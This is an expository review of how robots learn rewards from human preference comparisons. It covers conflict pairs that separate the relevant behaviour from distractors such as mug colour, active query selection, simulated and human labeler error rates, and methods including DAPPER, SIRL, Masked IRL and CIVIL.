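In the most detailed simulated comparison of all the methods, one-at-a-time selection needed the fewest questions. Among the batch methods, successive elimination did best and greedy selection worst, but all of them beat random questions. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) develops the same idea with a statistical model that rarely puts similar items in the same batch.

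These methods use features to measure whether two pairs are alike. With images, the features would have to come from the encoder, and a distractor can distort the similarity measure too. If colour changes the encoder's output more than tilt does, a "diverse" batch may contain many mug colours but little variety in the robot's behaviour.

Bıyık and Sadigh also asked ten people 150 questions each on a driving task and a ball-throwing task, choosing the questions by successive elimination. They report that 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and 100 for reasonable convergence on throwing. Active selection therefore doesn't guarantee that a few dozen answers will be enough, even when the reward has just four hand-written features and no deliberate distractors, as it did in both tasks.

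### Conflict pairs by design

An owner who can arrange the scene doesn't have to search for informative pairs. For example, the owner can record these two videos:

- A: a red mug on a plain tablecloth in dim light, carried well away from the edge
- B: a blue mug on a checked tablecloth in bright light, carried close to the edge

The owner picks A. If the answer is error-free, it rules out "bluer is better", "more checks are better" and "brighter is better" together, since all three predict B. Adding ten more distractors to B would let the same answer rule out ten more hypotheses of this form. The reversed pair puts the blue mug, the checks and the bright light in the video that keeps away from the edge. If the owner picks that video, the answer rules out the opposite hypotheses, such as "redder is better" and "dimmer is better".

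Two error-free answers are therefore enough for any number of distractors, if the learner considers only one feature at a time. With random pairs and 1,000 distractors that each agree with the preference 95% of the time, the same learner needs 194 answers. Mistakes raise the requirement of two answers, but not by much. If the owner picks the better video 88% of the time, ten answers, five for each kind of pair, give a 97% chance that the majority is right for both. Each answer should come from a separate recording, because a person who misjudges one video may misjudge it again.

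Real rewards combine features, however, and some combinations pass both tests. Suppose a reward gives 3 points for a blue mug, subtracts 3 for a checked cloth and gives 0.1 for staying away from the edge. In the first pair, the blue mug and checked cloth in B cancel out, so A scores 0.1 higher, which matches the owner's choice. The same thing happens in the reversed pair. But in a third pair, where the careful video has a red mug on a checked cloth and the careless one has a blue mug on a plain cloth, the careless video scores 5.9 points higher.

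It is therefore better to decide by coin toss which video gets more of each distractor, while making sure that the relevant feature always favours the same video. Ignoring ties, any reward built only from distractors is then wrong on half of the pairs on average. This is the q = 0.5 column of the earlier table, where 15 error-free comparisons were enough for 1,000 hypotheses. Here the hypotheses can be single distractors or mixtures of them. A reward that relies mainly on the table edge and slightly on colour will still rank every pair correctly, so the single-change test remains necessary.

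RAPL's rankings can be designed in a similar way. A ranking strongly teaches the encoder to ignore colour only when the best and worst videos share a colour and the second-best has a different one. About 37 of 150 random rankings meet this condition, so an owner who staged every ranking this way should need only about 37, though this saving has been calculated rather than measured.

Ordinary recordings rarely contain pairs in which every distractor conflicts with the relevant feature. If ten distractors each agree with the preference in 95% of pairs, independently of one another, all ten disagree with it in only about one pair in ten trillion. Even if each agrees in only 50% of pairs, all ten disagree in about one in a thousand. To get such pairs, the owner has to choose the mug, cloth and lighting for each recording and deliberately produce a bad run, for example by steering the arm towards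 the edge. A simulator makes all this easy, but some distractors are hard to vary separately even there because they are part of the motion itself. For example, increasing joint speed may also change how steadily the arm carries the mug.

### Pairs that differ only in a distractor

A simpler design uses the same motion twice with different mugs. The owner then has no reason to prefer either video, so a forced choice is random, but the program still uses it as evidence about colour. With four such pairs, there is a one-in-eight chance that the owner will pick the same colour every time.

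The owner therefore needs the option of answering "about equal". In the two-hypothesis example, an error-free forced choice between a blue and a red mug yields 0.31 bits. With the "about equal" option, the same comparison yields 1 bit, because the edge hypothesis predicts "about equal" and the colour hypothesis predicts "blue".

People don't say "about equal" every time two videos are equally good. Bıyık and colleagues use the model

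$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + r(B) - r(A)}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

where δ is the smallest difference in reward that the person can notice. P(B) has the same form as P(A), with the two videos exchanged. They set δ to 1 in their simulations. At that value, someone watching two equally good videos says "about equal" only 46% of the time. If a colour-lover's rewards for the two mugs differ by 2, the colour-only pair then yields about 0.17 bits, compared with 0.13 for a forced choice. A conflict pair with the same answer options yields 0.52 bits, about three times as much.

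Colour-only pairs are still useful because an "about equal" answer to one is evidence that the weight on colour is small. Picking the red mug in a conflict pair shows only that the edge outweighs colour, which is also true of a reward with weights of 1.8 on the edge and 0.2 on colour. The program can use an "about equal" answer by fitting the reward to a 50% chance for each video, which pushes their rewards closer together. An owner who has already said that colour doesn't matter can let the program add such labels to recoloured videos automatically, without any more human answers.

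Letting people answer "about equal" also helps the rules that select comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that this option greatly improved volume removal, although learning was still faster with information gain.

### DAPPER and pairs that are easy to judge

Kadokawa and colleagues take ease of judgement further with DAPPER, a method they tested on a four-legged walking robot. Many preference-learning systems keep improving a single policy, so the videos they show people look increasingly alike. DAPPER repeats the following steps instead:

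1. It trains a new walking policy from scratch. The policy earns reward for matching the learned preference and for moving in ways that a person could easily compare with earlier policies.
2. It pairs the new policy with earlier ones, giving some priority to pairs that a second network expects a person to be able to judge. The person answers ten questions, with "can't decide" as an option.
3. It retrains the reward on the clear answers, and trains the second network to predict which pairs lead to "can't decide".

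A simulated labeler answered the questions in the main experiments. To make it realistic, the researchers first showed 105 pairs of walking videos to five people, who couldn't decide on about 60% of the most similar pairs but decided on all of the most different ones. The researchers then programmed the labeler to return "can't decide" whenever the difference in quality between two walks was below a threshold. At the strictest of the three main thresholds, DAPPER needed the fewest answers to learn the target walk. A version without the reward for easily compared behaviour needed more than three times as many, and the ordinary single-policy method didn't learn the walk within 2,000 answers.

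Kadokawa and colleagues also varied the number of relevant features. The simulated labeler cared about two features of posture in one task, four features of gait in another, and all six in a third. All the methods needed more answers as the number rose. The methods other than DAPPER struggled badly with six features because they produced very few pairs that the labeler could judge. With several features to judge, one walk can have the right height and the wrong gait while the other has the reverse. The researchers suspect that even DAPPER may reach its limits with more features.

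The reported overall saving is about a factor of ten over earlier approaches, but DAPPER still needed hundreds of answers. Each answer took a person about 7 seconds, so the ten answers in a round took about 70 seconds of its 13 to 14 minutes. Training took most of the time. At that rate, 300 answers would take 35 minutes of a person's time and nearly seven hours in total.

These savings may not carry over to distractors. The reward was computed from a few hand-written measurements of the walk, without camera images, so it had no mug colours or tablecloths to ignore. DAPPER also looks for pairs that people can judge, and these don't necessarily separate colour from behaviour. An upright blue mug beside a tipped red one is easy to judge, but the person's choice doesn't show whether colour matters. The researchers found that prioritising easy pairs too heavily made learning less efficient, because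 the questions became too similar.

DAPPER's treatment of "can't decide" answers is also wrong for this purpose, because they train only the second network and not the reward. If an owner used DAPPER to ask about two videos that differ only in mug colour, the correct answer, "can't decide", would make the program avoid such pairs without lowering the reward's weight on colour.

### Selection with a representation learned from images

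Hirota and colleagues' experiments are closer to the mug task, because their encoder received camera images along with the arm's joint measurements. The person watched one video at a time and typed a correction, such as an instruction to move faster. The program then chose the next video by information gain. The researchers had already trained the encoder on pairs of motions with descriptions of how they differed, so the program used the corrections only to learn the reward.

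In simulation, the robot learned the reward faster from videos chosen this way than from videos chosen at random. The gain was smaller in a study with ten people and a real arm that had to fetch a spoon while avoiding a pan. Participants gave 20 corrections with each method, and their survey scores averaged 8.31% higher for active selection. They also rated the robot's best motion after every five corrections. Those ratings were higher for active selection too, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

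The researchers blame the small number of videos. Participants watched 20 videos per method from a pool of 32. If neither method repeated a video, the two sets shared at least eight, and would share an average of 12.5 if one set was chosen at random, so the choice of videos could hardly make much difference. An owner with a few dozen recordings should therefore expect less from active selection than the simulations suggest, and may gain more by making new recordings.

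The study didn't test whether the reward ignored distractors. Its encoder learned from descriptions of speed, distance to the pan and success with the spoon, so it had some guidance about what to represent before the first question.

### New videos from the robot's own behaviour

Another way to choose better comparisons is to ask about the robot's behavior under its current reward. If the learned reward makes an arm spin, the next videos will show it spinning, and the person can say this is bad. Tien and colleagues recommend interactive methods for separating relevant features from those that merely occur alongside them, but their own trial of the idea failed.

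They started with a reward fitted to recorded runs and a policy trained on it. In each round, they took ten new runs from the latest policy and labelled every pair of new runs and every pairing of a new run with an original one. They added these labels to the data, trained the reward and policy a little further, and repeated this 50 times. The learned reward still had very low test error, and the robot still performed badly under the true reward.

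If the trial started from 40 runs, the size of the smallest dataset, each round would add 445 comparisons, or about 22,000 over the 50 rounds. But the trial added only 500 new runs, and the ten in each round probably looked much alike because a single policy produced them.

Tien and colleagues describe this as active querying, but they didn't choose pairs by how informative each would be, so the trial provides little evidence about methods based on information gain or ensembles. It does show that new videos of the robot's mistakes are not always enough. Tien and colleagues don't explain why. Each round may have discouraged the latest bad behaviour, after which the policy learned another. Or the brief retraining may have given the new labels too little influence over a reward that already fitted the old ones.

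### When the pool contains no conflict

Selection rules can only choose among the videos they have or the behaviours the robot can produce. In the pool of upright blue mugs and tilted red ones, no pair can distinguish "upright is better" from "blue is better", so every pair has zero information gain for those two hypotheses. DAPPER's new policies would add new ways of moving, but they wouldn't replace the blue mug with a red one.

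If the program also decides when to stop, it may stop before it has learned the preference. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for example to account for the person's time, and prove that the program should stop once the penalty exceeds the gain for every available question. In a pool without conflict pairs, a program following this rule stops immediately, although it still gives colour and uprightness equal probability. The proof is correct for the questions available, but an owner who sees the program stop after 15 answers can't tell from this alone whether it has learned the preference or run out of useful videos.

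The owner can find out by having the program apply the same formula to edited copies of the videos, with the mug colours exchanged or the tablecloth replaced. If these edited pairs have a high information gain, the owner should stage and record them before asking anything else. If an ensemble gives them a low score, its members may share the same mistake. The owner can then run the single-change test on each member, since that test doesn't depend on disagreement.

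## Simulated labelers and real people

Most of the reported savings from active query selection come from experiments with simulated labelers, as does RAPL's learning curve. Many of these labelers never make mistakes, but real people do, and one wrong answer can matter a lot when conflict pairs are rare. For example, if a set of 59 comparisons contains three conflict pairs, one mistake on those pairs leaves two answers against colour and one in its favour.

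### How a simulated labeler answers

The simplest simulated labeler adds up the true reward over each video and always picks the higher total. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, call this unrealistic and give the labeler some human faults. Their labeler goes through four steps for each pair of clips:

1. If both clips have a total reward below a threshold, it skips the pair.
2. If the two totals differ by less than another threshold, it answers "equal".
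3. Otherwise it picks a clip at random, with probabilities from a version of the Bradley-Terry model.
4. With probability ε, it reverses that choice.

The model in the third step is

$$P(\text{B preferred to A}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(B)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}}, \qquad R = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

where r_t is the reward in frame t and H is the number of frames. The constant β sets how consistent the labeler is. For a reward difference of 2, it picks the better clip 88% of the time when β is 1, and 73% of the time when β is 0.5. At β = 0 it tosses a coin, and as β grows without limit it stops making mistakes.

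The constant γ makes the labeler give less weight to earlier frames than to later ones. If γ is 0.9, a tilted mug 25 frames before the end of the clip counts 7% as much as one in the last frame. If γ is 0.99, it counts 78% as much.

Lee and colleagues start from the perfect labeler and change one setting at a time.

| Labeler | Changed setting | How it judges mug videos |
|---|---|---|
| Random | β = 1 | Often wrong on close pairs, rarely on clear ones |
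| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Wrong on 10% of pairs, however clear |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Gives most weight to how the clip ends |
| Skipping | Skip threshold above 0 | Gives no answer when both runs are bad |
| Equal | Equality threshold above 0 | Answers "equal" when the runs are about as good |

The random labeler's error rate depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 turns a difference of 2 into 20, and a labeler with β = 1 then almost never picks the worse clip. Two experiments that both use β = 1 can therefore have very different error rates.

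Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods with these labelers on two simulated walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct, including with the skipping and equal labelers, but often did badly with the mistaken and random labelers. Label smoothing, which trains the program to be less certain of every label, didn't help. On the harder walking task, a four-legged robot learned more from the skipping and equal labelers than from the perfect one, which had to choose a winner even when two clips were nearly identical.

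The robots' inputs were measurements of their own joints and bodies. Lee and colleagues left out camera images because learning a representation would add problems of its own. Their results therefore show that wrong labels harm preference learning in general, but not how wrong labels affect an encoder's use of mug colour.

### Label noise combined with distractors

Tien and colleagues used the same model of human error in their own simulated tasks, where the reward network's inputs included known distractors. They tested the random, skipping and mistaken labelers, along with a milder short-sighted one (γ = 0.99). Policy performance fell sharply, but accuracy on test comparisons stayed high. With the random and skipping labelers, test accuracy was at least as high as with the perfect labeler, even though the policies were far worse.

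In the experiments that varied the amount of data, the random labeler mislabelled only 2.7% of 7,140 comparisons (about 195) and 2.9% of 52,326 (about 1,500). More data did not reduce the harm from these errors. The larger noisy dataset seemed to give worse policies than the smaller one, although the share of wrong labels was almost the same.

Noise and distractors together did more harm than either alone. For example, the trained robot strayed further from the situations in its training data when both were present. The researchers measured this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of situations are distributed identically and grows as they differ. The table gives their results for the feeding task.

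| Reward network's inputs | Perfect labeler | Random labeler |
|---|---|---|
| With distractors | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Without distractors | 7.0 | 8.0 |

Label errors nearly tripled the divergence when distractors were present, but raised it by only about 15% when they were absent. In Reacher with the largest dataset, however, the divergence fell slightly, from 7.4 to 6.7.

A likely reason for the combined effect is that distractors give the network a way to fit wrong answers. Suppose the owner mistakenly prefers a slightly tilted blue mug to an upright red one. The network can fit this answer by putting a small weight on blueness, which it couldn't do using uprightness alone. In a dataset that uses each run in hundreds of pairs, one unusual run can produce many wrong answers that favour the same distractor. This explanation is consistent with the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

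EPIC distances weakly support the same conclusion. For situations from the training data in the feeding task with distractors, they correspond to a correlation with the true reward of about 0.96 for the reward fitted to noisy labels and 0.95 for the one fitted to perfect labels. In situations the robot reached while optimising, the order reversed, with 0.95 for noisy labels and 0.97 for perfect ones. These differences are small and come from three training runs, so the drop in policy performance is the stronger evidence.

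Skipping questions was harmless or helpful in Lee and colleagues' experiments but harmful in Tien and colleagues'. The difference may come from when the questions were asked. Lee and colleagues asked about new behaviour as the robots learned, so later questions could make up for skipped ones. Tien and colleagues fitted their rewards to a fixed dataset, where skipping removed comparisons between two bad runs and nothing replaced them. A mug owner with 40 recorded videos is closer to Tien and colleagues' case, and should probably answer comparisons between two bad runs whenever one is clearly worse.

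### Similarity queries with a perfect labeler

Bobu and colleagues tested similarity queries first with a simulated labeler and then with people. They used the same total number of answers in both tests, so the two can be compared, which few other robotics studies allow.

Their method, SIRL, trains the encoder before anyone states a preference. Suppose a person sees three behaviours and says that A and B are the most alike. The program adjusts the encoder to reduce

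$$\max(d(A,B) - d(A,C) + \alpha,\; 0) + \max(d(A,B) - d(B,C) + \alpha,\; 0)$$

where d is the squared distance between two behaviours in the representation and α is a safety margin. The loss reaches zero once C is further from both A and B than they are from each other, by at least α. If A and B involve similar behaviour but different mugs, this training pulls them together and reduces the contribution of mug colour.

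The researchers used two simulated environments, neither of which used camera images. In GridRobot, a robot crosses a 5-by-5 grid containing a laptop and two obstacles. Each behaviour consists of 19 numbers, and the four relevant features are the distances to the three objects and the robot's final angle. In JacoRobot, a seven-joint arm carries an object over a table near a person and a laptop. Each behaviour consists of 2,037 numbers (21 time steps of 97), which record the positions and rotations of the joints and objects. The relevant features are height above the table, uprightness, distance from the laptop and distance from the person.

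The simulated labeler calculated the four relevant features for each of the three behaviours and picked the two behaviours with the closest values. The researchers then measured how accurately a linear model could recover the relevant features from the encoder's output. They also fitted 20 new rewards to it, using between 10 and 190 comparisons for each, and checked how well these rewards predicted further comparisons.

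The number of similarity answers the encoder needed depended on the environment. In GridRobot, rewards built on an encoder trained with 100 answers were about as accurate as those built on one trained with 1,000. In JacoRobot, SIRL did not beat an encoder with random weights at 100 answers, but it did with more. At 1,000 answers, it did better than every alternative in both environments. Seeing no improvement after 100 similarity queries on a complex scene is therefore not a good reason to stop collecting them.

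The alternatives included encoders trained on the same number of preference comparisons, either from one simulated person or divided among 10 or 50. These often did worse than encoders with random weights. The researchers suggest that they learned features that merely correlated with the training answers. With 50 people, there were also at most 20 answers from each. This result doesn't contradict RAPL's success with a single preference, because it concerns encoders meant to be reused for many different preferences.

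### Similarity queries with ten people

For the user study, Bobu and colleagues simplified JacoRobot to two relevant features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Ten people aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background, answered 100 similarity queries each. The researchers trained one shared encoder on all 1,000 answers.

Each participant then received a scenario that implied a preference, such as smoke in the kitchen, which meant the arm should stay high above the table. They answered 100 comparisons according to that preference. The researchers fitted a separate reward for each person to 70 of their comparisons and tested it on the other 30, repeating this for 50 random splits.

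The trained encoder recovered the two features with about half the error of an encoder with random weights, and the rewards built on it were more accurate. The table shows how much more accurate they were in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics. One standard deviation is the typical spread between rewards fitted with the same encoder.

| Comparisons used for the rewards | Advantage over random weights | p-value |
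|---|---|---|
| From participants | 1.1 standard deviations | 0.025 |
| From a participant left out of encoder training | 1.0 standard deviations | 0.043 |
| From a simulated labeler | 1.8 standard deviations | below 0.001 |

For the middle row, the researchers trained the encoder on nine people's similarity answers and fitted the reward to the tenth person's comparisons. The accuracy was almost the same as when the tenth person had helped train the encoder. For the mug robot, this suggests the owner doesn't have to answer all the similarity queries. Ten friends or paid annotators could answer 100 each, provided they agree on which features matter.

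Bobu and colleagues write that the effect was much smaller with people than in simulation. They partly blame the interface. Participants could rotate the view, but some judged similarity differently depending on the angle, because the screen showed a three-dimensional motion in two dimensions. This made the camera angle a distractor for people too. Some also found it hard to weigh the two features against each other, for example when A and B were equally high but A and C were equally far from the laptop. A simulated labeler avoids this problem by weighting the features with a fixed formula. These explanations rest on what participants reported, and the study didn't compare interfaces.

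Noise in the comparisons probably explains less of the gap. Replacing the participants' comparisons with simulated ones improved accuracy only slightly for both encoders. Some of that improvement may come from having fewer errors in the test answers. A reward that is right 80% of the time will score only 74% if 10% of the test answers are wrong.

The study supports a narrower claim than its headline result suggests. The baseline was an encoder that had received no human answers, so the study doesn't show whether 1,000 similarity answers work better than 1,000 ordinary comparisons when both come from people. The researchers also told participants which two features mattered, and remarked that they had almost "engineered" the participants' view of the task.

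### How often people answer wrongly

In their walking-robot study, Kadokawa and colleagues measured people's errors under favourable conditions. Five participants watched a reference video of the target walk, then judged which of two other walks was closer to it in body height and tilt. They could also press a "can't decide" button, which probably improved their accuracy by letting them avoid guessing. When they did choose a walk, they were right more than 80% of the time even on the hardest pairs, and always right on clearly different ones.

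Other measurements suggest similar rates. *MENTOR* (2024), which uses human feedback to guide robots and other simulated agents, found that people's labels differed from a script's in 10% to 20% of cases. Learning was about as fast with human labels as with scripted ones in two tasks, pushing a block with an arm and navigating four rooms. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) gives mistake rates of 5% to 10% for people comparing clips of Atari games. Simulated mistakes at those rates made little difference in most games but did serious harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge.

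In the Atari experiments in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), 5,500 human answers often worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. At that rate, matching RAPL's 150 simulated rankings would take roughly 250 human ones. However, the human results came from a single training run per game, and the researchers suggest causes for the gap besides mistakes, such as contractors disagreeing with one another and working at an uneven pace.

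Agreement between people gives another estimate of labeler error. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that researchers comparing text summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. If two people share the same preference and each makes independent errors at rate e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Under these assumptions, the error rates are about 23% and 11%. Agreement rose to about 95% on pairs the researchers had discussed, which implies an error rate under 3%. Judging robots is a different task from judging summaries, but talking through a few difficult videos before labelling takes little time and might also reduce errors.

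An owner working alone can use the same formula by answering some pairs twice, some time apart and with the videos swapped left to right. If 18% of the answers change, that suggests an error rate of about 10%. This check misses any error that the owner makes consistently.

People can disagree with a known reward without making an error, though. In *Residual Reward Models*, a 2025 paper on robot preference learning, five volunteers compared clips of simulated behaviour. For some pairs, most preferred the clip with the lower true reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Those answers would be mistakes by a simulated labeler's standard, but they accurately reflected what the volunteers wanted. The interface also displayed each clip's true total reward to help with ambiguous pairs, which probably made the volunteers' answers more like a simulated labeler's.

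Answering also takes longer when the person works with a physical robot. Participants in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) averaged 27 seconds per query and answered about 15 in total. At that speed, 149 comparisons would take 67 minutes, compared with 17 minutes at 7 seconds each.

### The elimination formula with wrong answers

The elimination formula assumed that the owner never makes a mistake, so the learner could drop a feature as soon as one answer contradicted it. If the owner sometimes makes mistakes, the learner can instead keep whichever feature agrees with the most answers. The following extension is this reference's own calculation. It assumes that each answer has the same probability e of being wrong, with e below one half, and that errors are independent of one another and of what the videos show.

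Only conflict pairs can separate uprightness from blueness, and blueness does at least as well as uprightness if the owner gets half or more of them wrong. For k conflict pairs, a standard probability bound puts the chance of this at no more than

$$\left(2\sqrt{e(1-e)}\right)^k$$

The number of conflict pairs varies by chance, and each random pair is one with probability 1 − q. Averaging over that number gives the original formula with q replaced by

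$$q' = q + (1-q)\cdot 2\sqrt{e(1-e)}$$

For q = 0.95 and e = 0.1, the square root is 0.3, so q′ is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98. The table gives the resulting number of comparisons for a 5% chance of failure. In the second column, the owner has staged every pair as a conflict pair, so q is 0.

| Wrong answers | One distractor, all conflict pairs | One distractor, q = 0.5 | One distractor, q = 0.95 | 1,000 distractors, q = 0.95 |
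|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 5 | 59 | 194 |
| 5% | 4 | 10 | 105 | 347 |
| 10% | 6 | 14 | 149 | 491 |
| 20% | 14 | 29 | 299 | 986 |
| 30% | 35 | 71 | 717 | 2,368 |

For one distractor at q = 0.95, the number of comparisons needed rises from 59 with no errors to 149 at 10% error and 299 at 20%. These figures are high because the bound overstates the chance of failure. Calculating that chance directly gives about 95 comparisons at 10% error and 170 at 20%. As before, all of these figures cover only the choice between single features.

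Staging conflict pairs saves even more answers in absolute terms when people make mistakes. At a 20% error rate, 14 staged comparisons replace 299 random ones. However, the error rate on conflict pairs is what matters, so the difference in behaviour within each pair should be easy for people to see.

### Errors that don't average out

Independent errors average out as the number of answers grows. People also make errors that depend on the time, the person answering or the distractor itself, and the formula doesn't account for any of these.

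Fatigue makes later answers less useful. In the table, 20% error requires about twice as many comparisons as 10%, so if an owner's error rate rises from 10% to 20% after an hour, each further answer is only about half as informative. *CRED* (2026), a study of active query selection, asked participants six questions per task and limited itself to three experimental conditions to avoid tiring them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asked ten per task, with two tasks in each of four conditions, or 80 questions for anyone who completed all four. Studies this short reveal little about how people answer in the third hour of labelling.

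Preferences can also change during labelling. The owner may at first care only about spills, then notice after 50 videos that the arm passes close to a laptop and start choosing videos where it keeps away. The early answers were correct when given but contradict the later ones. Training on both sets teaches the program a compromise the owner never wanted. An owner who notices such a change should answer the affected pairs again.

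Disagreement between people causes a similar problem. Suppose the owner wants mugs carried low and a flatmate wants them carried high. If each answers half the comparisons, height predicts the pooled answers no better than chance, and any distractor that matches slightly more than half of them will look like a better explanation. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's faulty labelers to groups of simulated users with different preferences, and tests how well a program can sort those users into clusters. An owner with only two labelers can keep their answers separate and fit a reward to each set.

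The most harmful errors are those that follow a distractor. Suppose again that colour agrees with the preference in 95% of comparisons. An owner drawn to the blue mug might choose it in four out of five conflict pairs and answer everything else correctly. Only 4% of answers would be wrong, fewer than in most of the studies above. But the answers to conflict pairs would favour blue four to one, and more comparisons would strengthen the program's evidence that colour is what matters. None of B-Pref's labelers can reproduce this, because their errors depend only on the true reward or on chance. Nobody appears to have measured how often people make such errors when judging robot videos.

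An owner can check for this bias by comparing videos of the same motion with different mugs, in random order and without an "about equal" option. Someone with no colour preference would pick the same colour at least 15 times out of 20 in only about 4% of such tests. After such a result, the owner has to decide whether colour is relevant. If the owner does like blue mugs, colour belongs in the reward. If not, the program should override those answers by assigning equal rewards to recoloured copies of the same video.

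## Using language, named features and vision-language models to save comparisons

An owner who thinks mug colour is irrelevant could tell the robot so. With comparisons, the owner can only show this indirectly, by repeatedly choosing upright mugs of different colours until the choices give little evidence that colour matters.

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* that a comparison carries at most one bit of information. Usually very little of that information concerns colour. If the program assigns equal probability to "upright is better" and "blue is better", and only one random pair in twenty is a conflict pair, an error-free answer yields on average 0.05 bits about which is true. The sentence "colour doesn't matter" settles the question at once. It also covers the colour of the tablecloth, the dishes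 and any mug the owner buys later, and it works when colour matches the preference perfectly or never varies, where no number of comparisons is enough.

Naming the relevant features can save even more comparisons. In the earlier example of three equally important features among 1,000, ruling out the wrong rewards took 468 comparisons. If the owner names the three features, only eight rewards remain, one for each combination of positive and negative weights. If the features vary independently and follow bell curves, each wrong reward ranks at least 39% of pairs differently from the right one, and the elimination formula gives 10 comparisons. This is a best case because it assumes the program can identify exactly which of its inputs the owner means.

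A correction to the robot's behaviour, such as "move farther from the stove", is also more informative than a comparison. Someone who mentions the stove and not the speed probably cares more about the stove. In a user study by Yang and colleagues, participants rated learning from such corrections 23.9% higher than learning from comparisons, and it was 11.3% more time-efficient. But a correction identifies only what matters, so the program still has to infer which features to ignore.

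### From a sentence to a training rule

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, show one way to put a sentence to use. Their robot arm delivers a coffee mug, and its inputs are 19 measurements of positions and rotations. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the person's instruction and a description of the inputs, then marks each input as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). While fitting the reward r to demonstrations, the program adds the penalty

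$$\sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\,\left| r(s^{(j)}) - r(s) \right|$$

where s is the original set of inputs and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same set with random noise added to input j. This turns the single-change test into a training rule: the program changes one irrelevant input and penalises any change in the reward.

In the earlier example of upright blue mugs, the fitted reward gave 1.8 points for blue and 0.2 for upright. The noise lies between 0 and 1, so adding it to the colour input changes the reward by 0.9 on average. A reward based only on uprightness has no penalty, so the program can now select it without further answers.

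A simpler method is to set every irrelevant input to zero, but this removes uprightness completely if the language model wrongly marks it as irrelevant. The penalty only discourages the reward from using uprightness, so the demonstrations can still make the reward depend on it. *Masked IRL* reports up to 15% better performance than earlier language-based methods, with up to 4.7 times less data. Those data were demonstrations, so the saving doesn't convert directly into comparisons.

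### Asking people about edited scenes

No single input in a camera image represents mug colour, so the program has to change the colour by editing the image. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) do this in simulation in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, with policies that learn from images and demonstrations.

They first checked whether people could name the relevant features without help. Five people watched a simulated arm fail at tabletop tasks and picked the relevant concepts from a list. None did better than chance. Two listed too many concepts because they weren't sure what could affect the robot, and the other three listed too few. For example, when the task was to put an object on the blue pan, they picked the goal's colour but not its shape, because they didn't imagine the goal could be anything except a pan.

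An unnecessary feature on the list leaves a distractor for comparisons to remove, but a missing feature may cause the encoder to discard information the reward depends on, which comparisons can't restore without retraining the encoder.

Peng and colleagues therefore show people an example of what might have caused the failure:

1. The robot fails, for instance by crashing when it reaches for a glass mug, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour once.
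2. The program edits the scene and reruns the robot's policy. It looks for the smallest number of edits that makes the robot's actions match the demonstration.
3. The person sees the failed run beside the successful run in the edited scene, where the mug might now be ceramic.
4. The person answers whether the changed concept should matter.
5. If it shouldn't, the program copies the demonstration into scenes with every other version of that concept and trains the policy on the copies.

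One answer can therefore have a large effect. The tabletop environment has 81 colours, so "colour doesn't matter" turns one demonstration into dozens.

Twenty people gave 240 responses about failures in three simulated environments. The edited runs helped them identify the cause in all three, and helped most in the tabletop one, which had the longest list of concepts. Some of the improvement may come from a second look, since the described procedure has people judge the failed run alone before seeing the edited one.

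When the changed concept did matter, as colour does for "go to the blue object", participants said so 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, they would have told the robot to ignore something relevant. People make mistakes at similar rates when comparing hard pairs, but a wrong answer here does more damage because the program turns it into many wrong demonstrations. Asking the same question about two different failures would help guard against this with little extra effort.

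More accurate answers led to better policies when the researchers tested each policy on ten new tasks with the same goal. For training, they edited the correct concept as often as participants had identified it and a random concept the rest of the time, rather than using each participant's own answers. An oracle supplied the demonstrations, but a real owner would have to give them.

The method needs an image editor and a list of everything that might change. If tablecloth pattern isn't on the list, the person is never asked about it. The person also can't give a mixed answer, such as saying that blue and green mugs are interchangeable but red ones are different.

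### Markers and speech during a demonstration

*CIVIL* describes an interface built at Virginia Tech that lets a teacher point out what matters while demonstrating a task. The teacher sticks small printed cubes on the important objects and names objects aloud while steering the robot arm. Placing the cubes took participants less than 15 seconds. A camera tracks the cubes, and a segmentation model finds the named objects in each image. The program then blacks out everything else.

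The encoder and policy first learn from the blacked-out images, with the cube positions as extra guidance. A second network then learns to produce the same features from ordinary images, so the finished robot doesn't need cubes or speech.

The second network can also learn from scenes in which someone has marked and named the objects without demonstrating a task. If the tablecloth never varied in the demonstrations, someone may be able to fix this with little effort by laying a new cloth, marking the mug and recording some images.

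The interface can exclude whole objects but not individual properties of an object. A box around the mug contains its colour as well as its tilt, so the distractor, colour, is still visible in the blacked-out images. The method therefore suits background clutter much better than mug colour, for which the owner would also need recoloured images.

The strongest evidence about distractors comes from four real tasks that an expert taught with 10 or 20 demonstrations each. In one, the robot had to stir vegetables or scoop meat. The demonstrations always included a tomato can when the robot stirred and a sauce bottle when it scooped, but the tests broke this pattern. *CIVIL* reports significantly higher success than two other methods across all four tasks. One of those methods received images of the relevant objects cut out from the background, but succeeded less than 15% of the time. It also received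 the full image, which may have exposed it to the distractors, and its object detector often failed when the gripper touched something.

Ten students then taught the arm to place a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, they gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations or about 9 with markers and speech. The researchers pooled the demonstrations and trained on seven minutes' worth from each method. The robot succeeded more than 77% of the time with markers and speech, compared with about 40% without. Each method had nine test scenes and three training runs, so these rates would mean about 21 successes out of 27 with markers and speech and about 11 without.

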